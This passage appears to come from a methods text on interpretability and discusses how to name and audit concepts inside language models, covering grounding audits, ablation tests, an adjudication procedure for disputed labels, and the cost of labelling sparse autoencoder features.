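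The two researchers judged separately, but their judgments were not fully independent because both started from labels that language models had proposed, which may have influenced them in the same way. Asking them to write their own labels first would have avoided this problem and shown how often people agreed without help.

### Auditing names against evidence

An audit can also separate proposing a label from checking it. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, do this for concepts they build into a language model. Small modules attached to some of the model's layers turn a text into a short list of concept strengths. The model's final prediction, such as whether a comment is toxic, depends on these strengths. Nobody labels the concepts during training.

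After training, Ranjbar and colleagues collect the phrases and texts most characteristic of each concept. A language model helps propose names and judge them. The researchers then audit the chosen name by checking whether the evidence supports it, because a generated name can sound convincing even when the evidence is weak.

A separate test checks whether the model relies on the concepts. It removes the concepts that most support a prediction and compares the effect with that of removing the same number at random. In a task where the model had to fill in a missing verb, removing the supporting concepts had a much stronger effect. The concepts for emotions and toxic comments were also sensitive to this kind of intervention. However, building the concepts into the model made it less accurate than an ordinary model at classifying emotions, although it came close on toxic comments.

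Both tests are necessary because a concept can pass one and fail the other. Its name can fit the evidence perfectly even if the model doesn't use the concept. Removing an important concept would have the same effect whether it was named "insults" or "gardening", so that test can't show whether the name is right.

A label that is too broad can still pass a grounding audit unless the referee also sees near misses. For example, "negative language" could pass for a concept that responds only to insults.

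### Adjudication and a record of dissent

For a concept that matters to a study's conclusion, these methods could be combined. Suppose that one person labels a concept "wheel" and another labels it "round object":

1. Both people write their labels independently, using the same strong and weak examples, before seeing anyone else's suggestions. The researchers calculate agreement at this stage, because discussion will raise it.
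2. They compare the concept with similar ones. If another concept responds only to wheels, "wheel" may be too narrow for this one.
3. They look for inputs that would separate the two labels, such as plates and clocks, and measure the concept's activity on them.
4. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, a third person chooses a label according to the codebook and writes down the reason.
5. The published record keeps both original labels, the test results and the final decision.

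The third step should come before the fourth because a confident or senior colleague can win a discussion without being right. The record should keep both labels because the minority's label is sometimes better, as "round thing" was in an earlier example. Barrett and colleagues likewise published all three annotators' answers for each text instead of combining them into one.

The main drawback is the time it takes. If two people spent five minutes each on every feature of an SAE with 65,536 features, they would need almost 11,000 hours before any adjudication. Checking a random sample takes much less time. If 20 out of 100 randomly chosen labels failed, the failure rate for the whole SAE would probably be between 13% and 29%. Researchers would then know roughly how far to trust a search of the labels, but not which of the unchecked labels were wrong.
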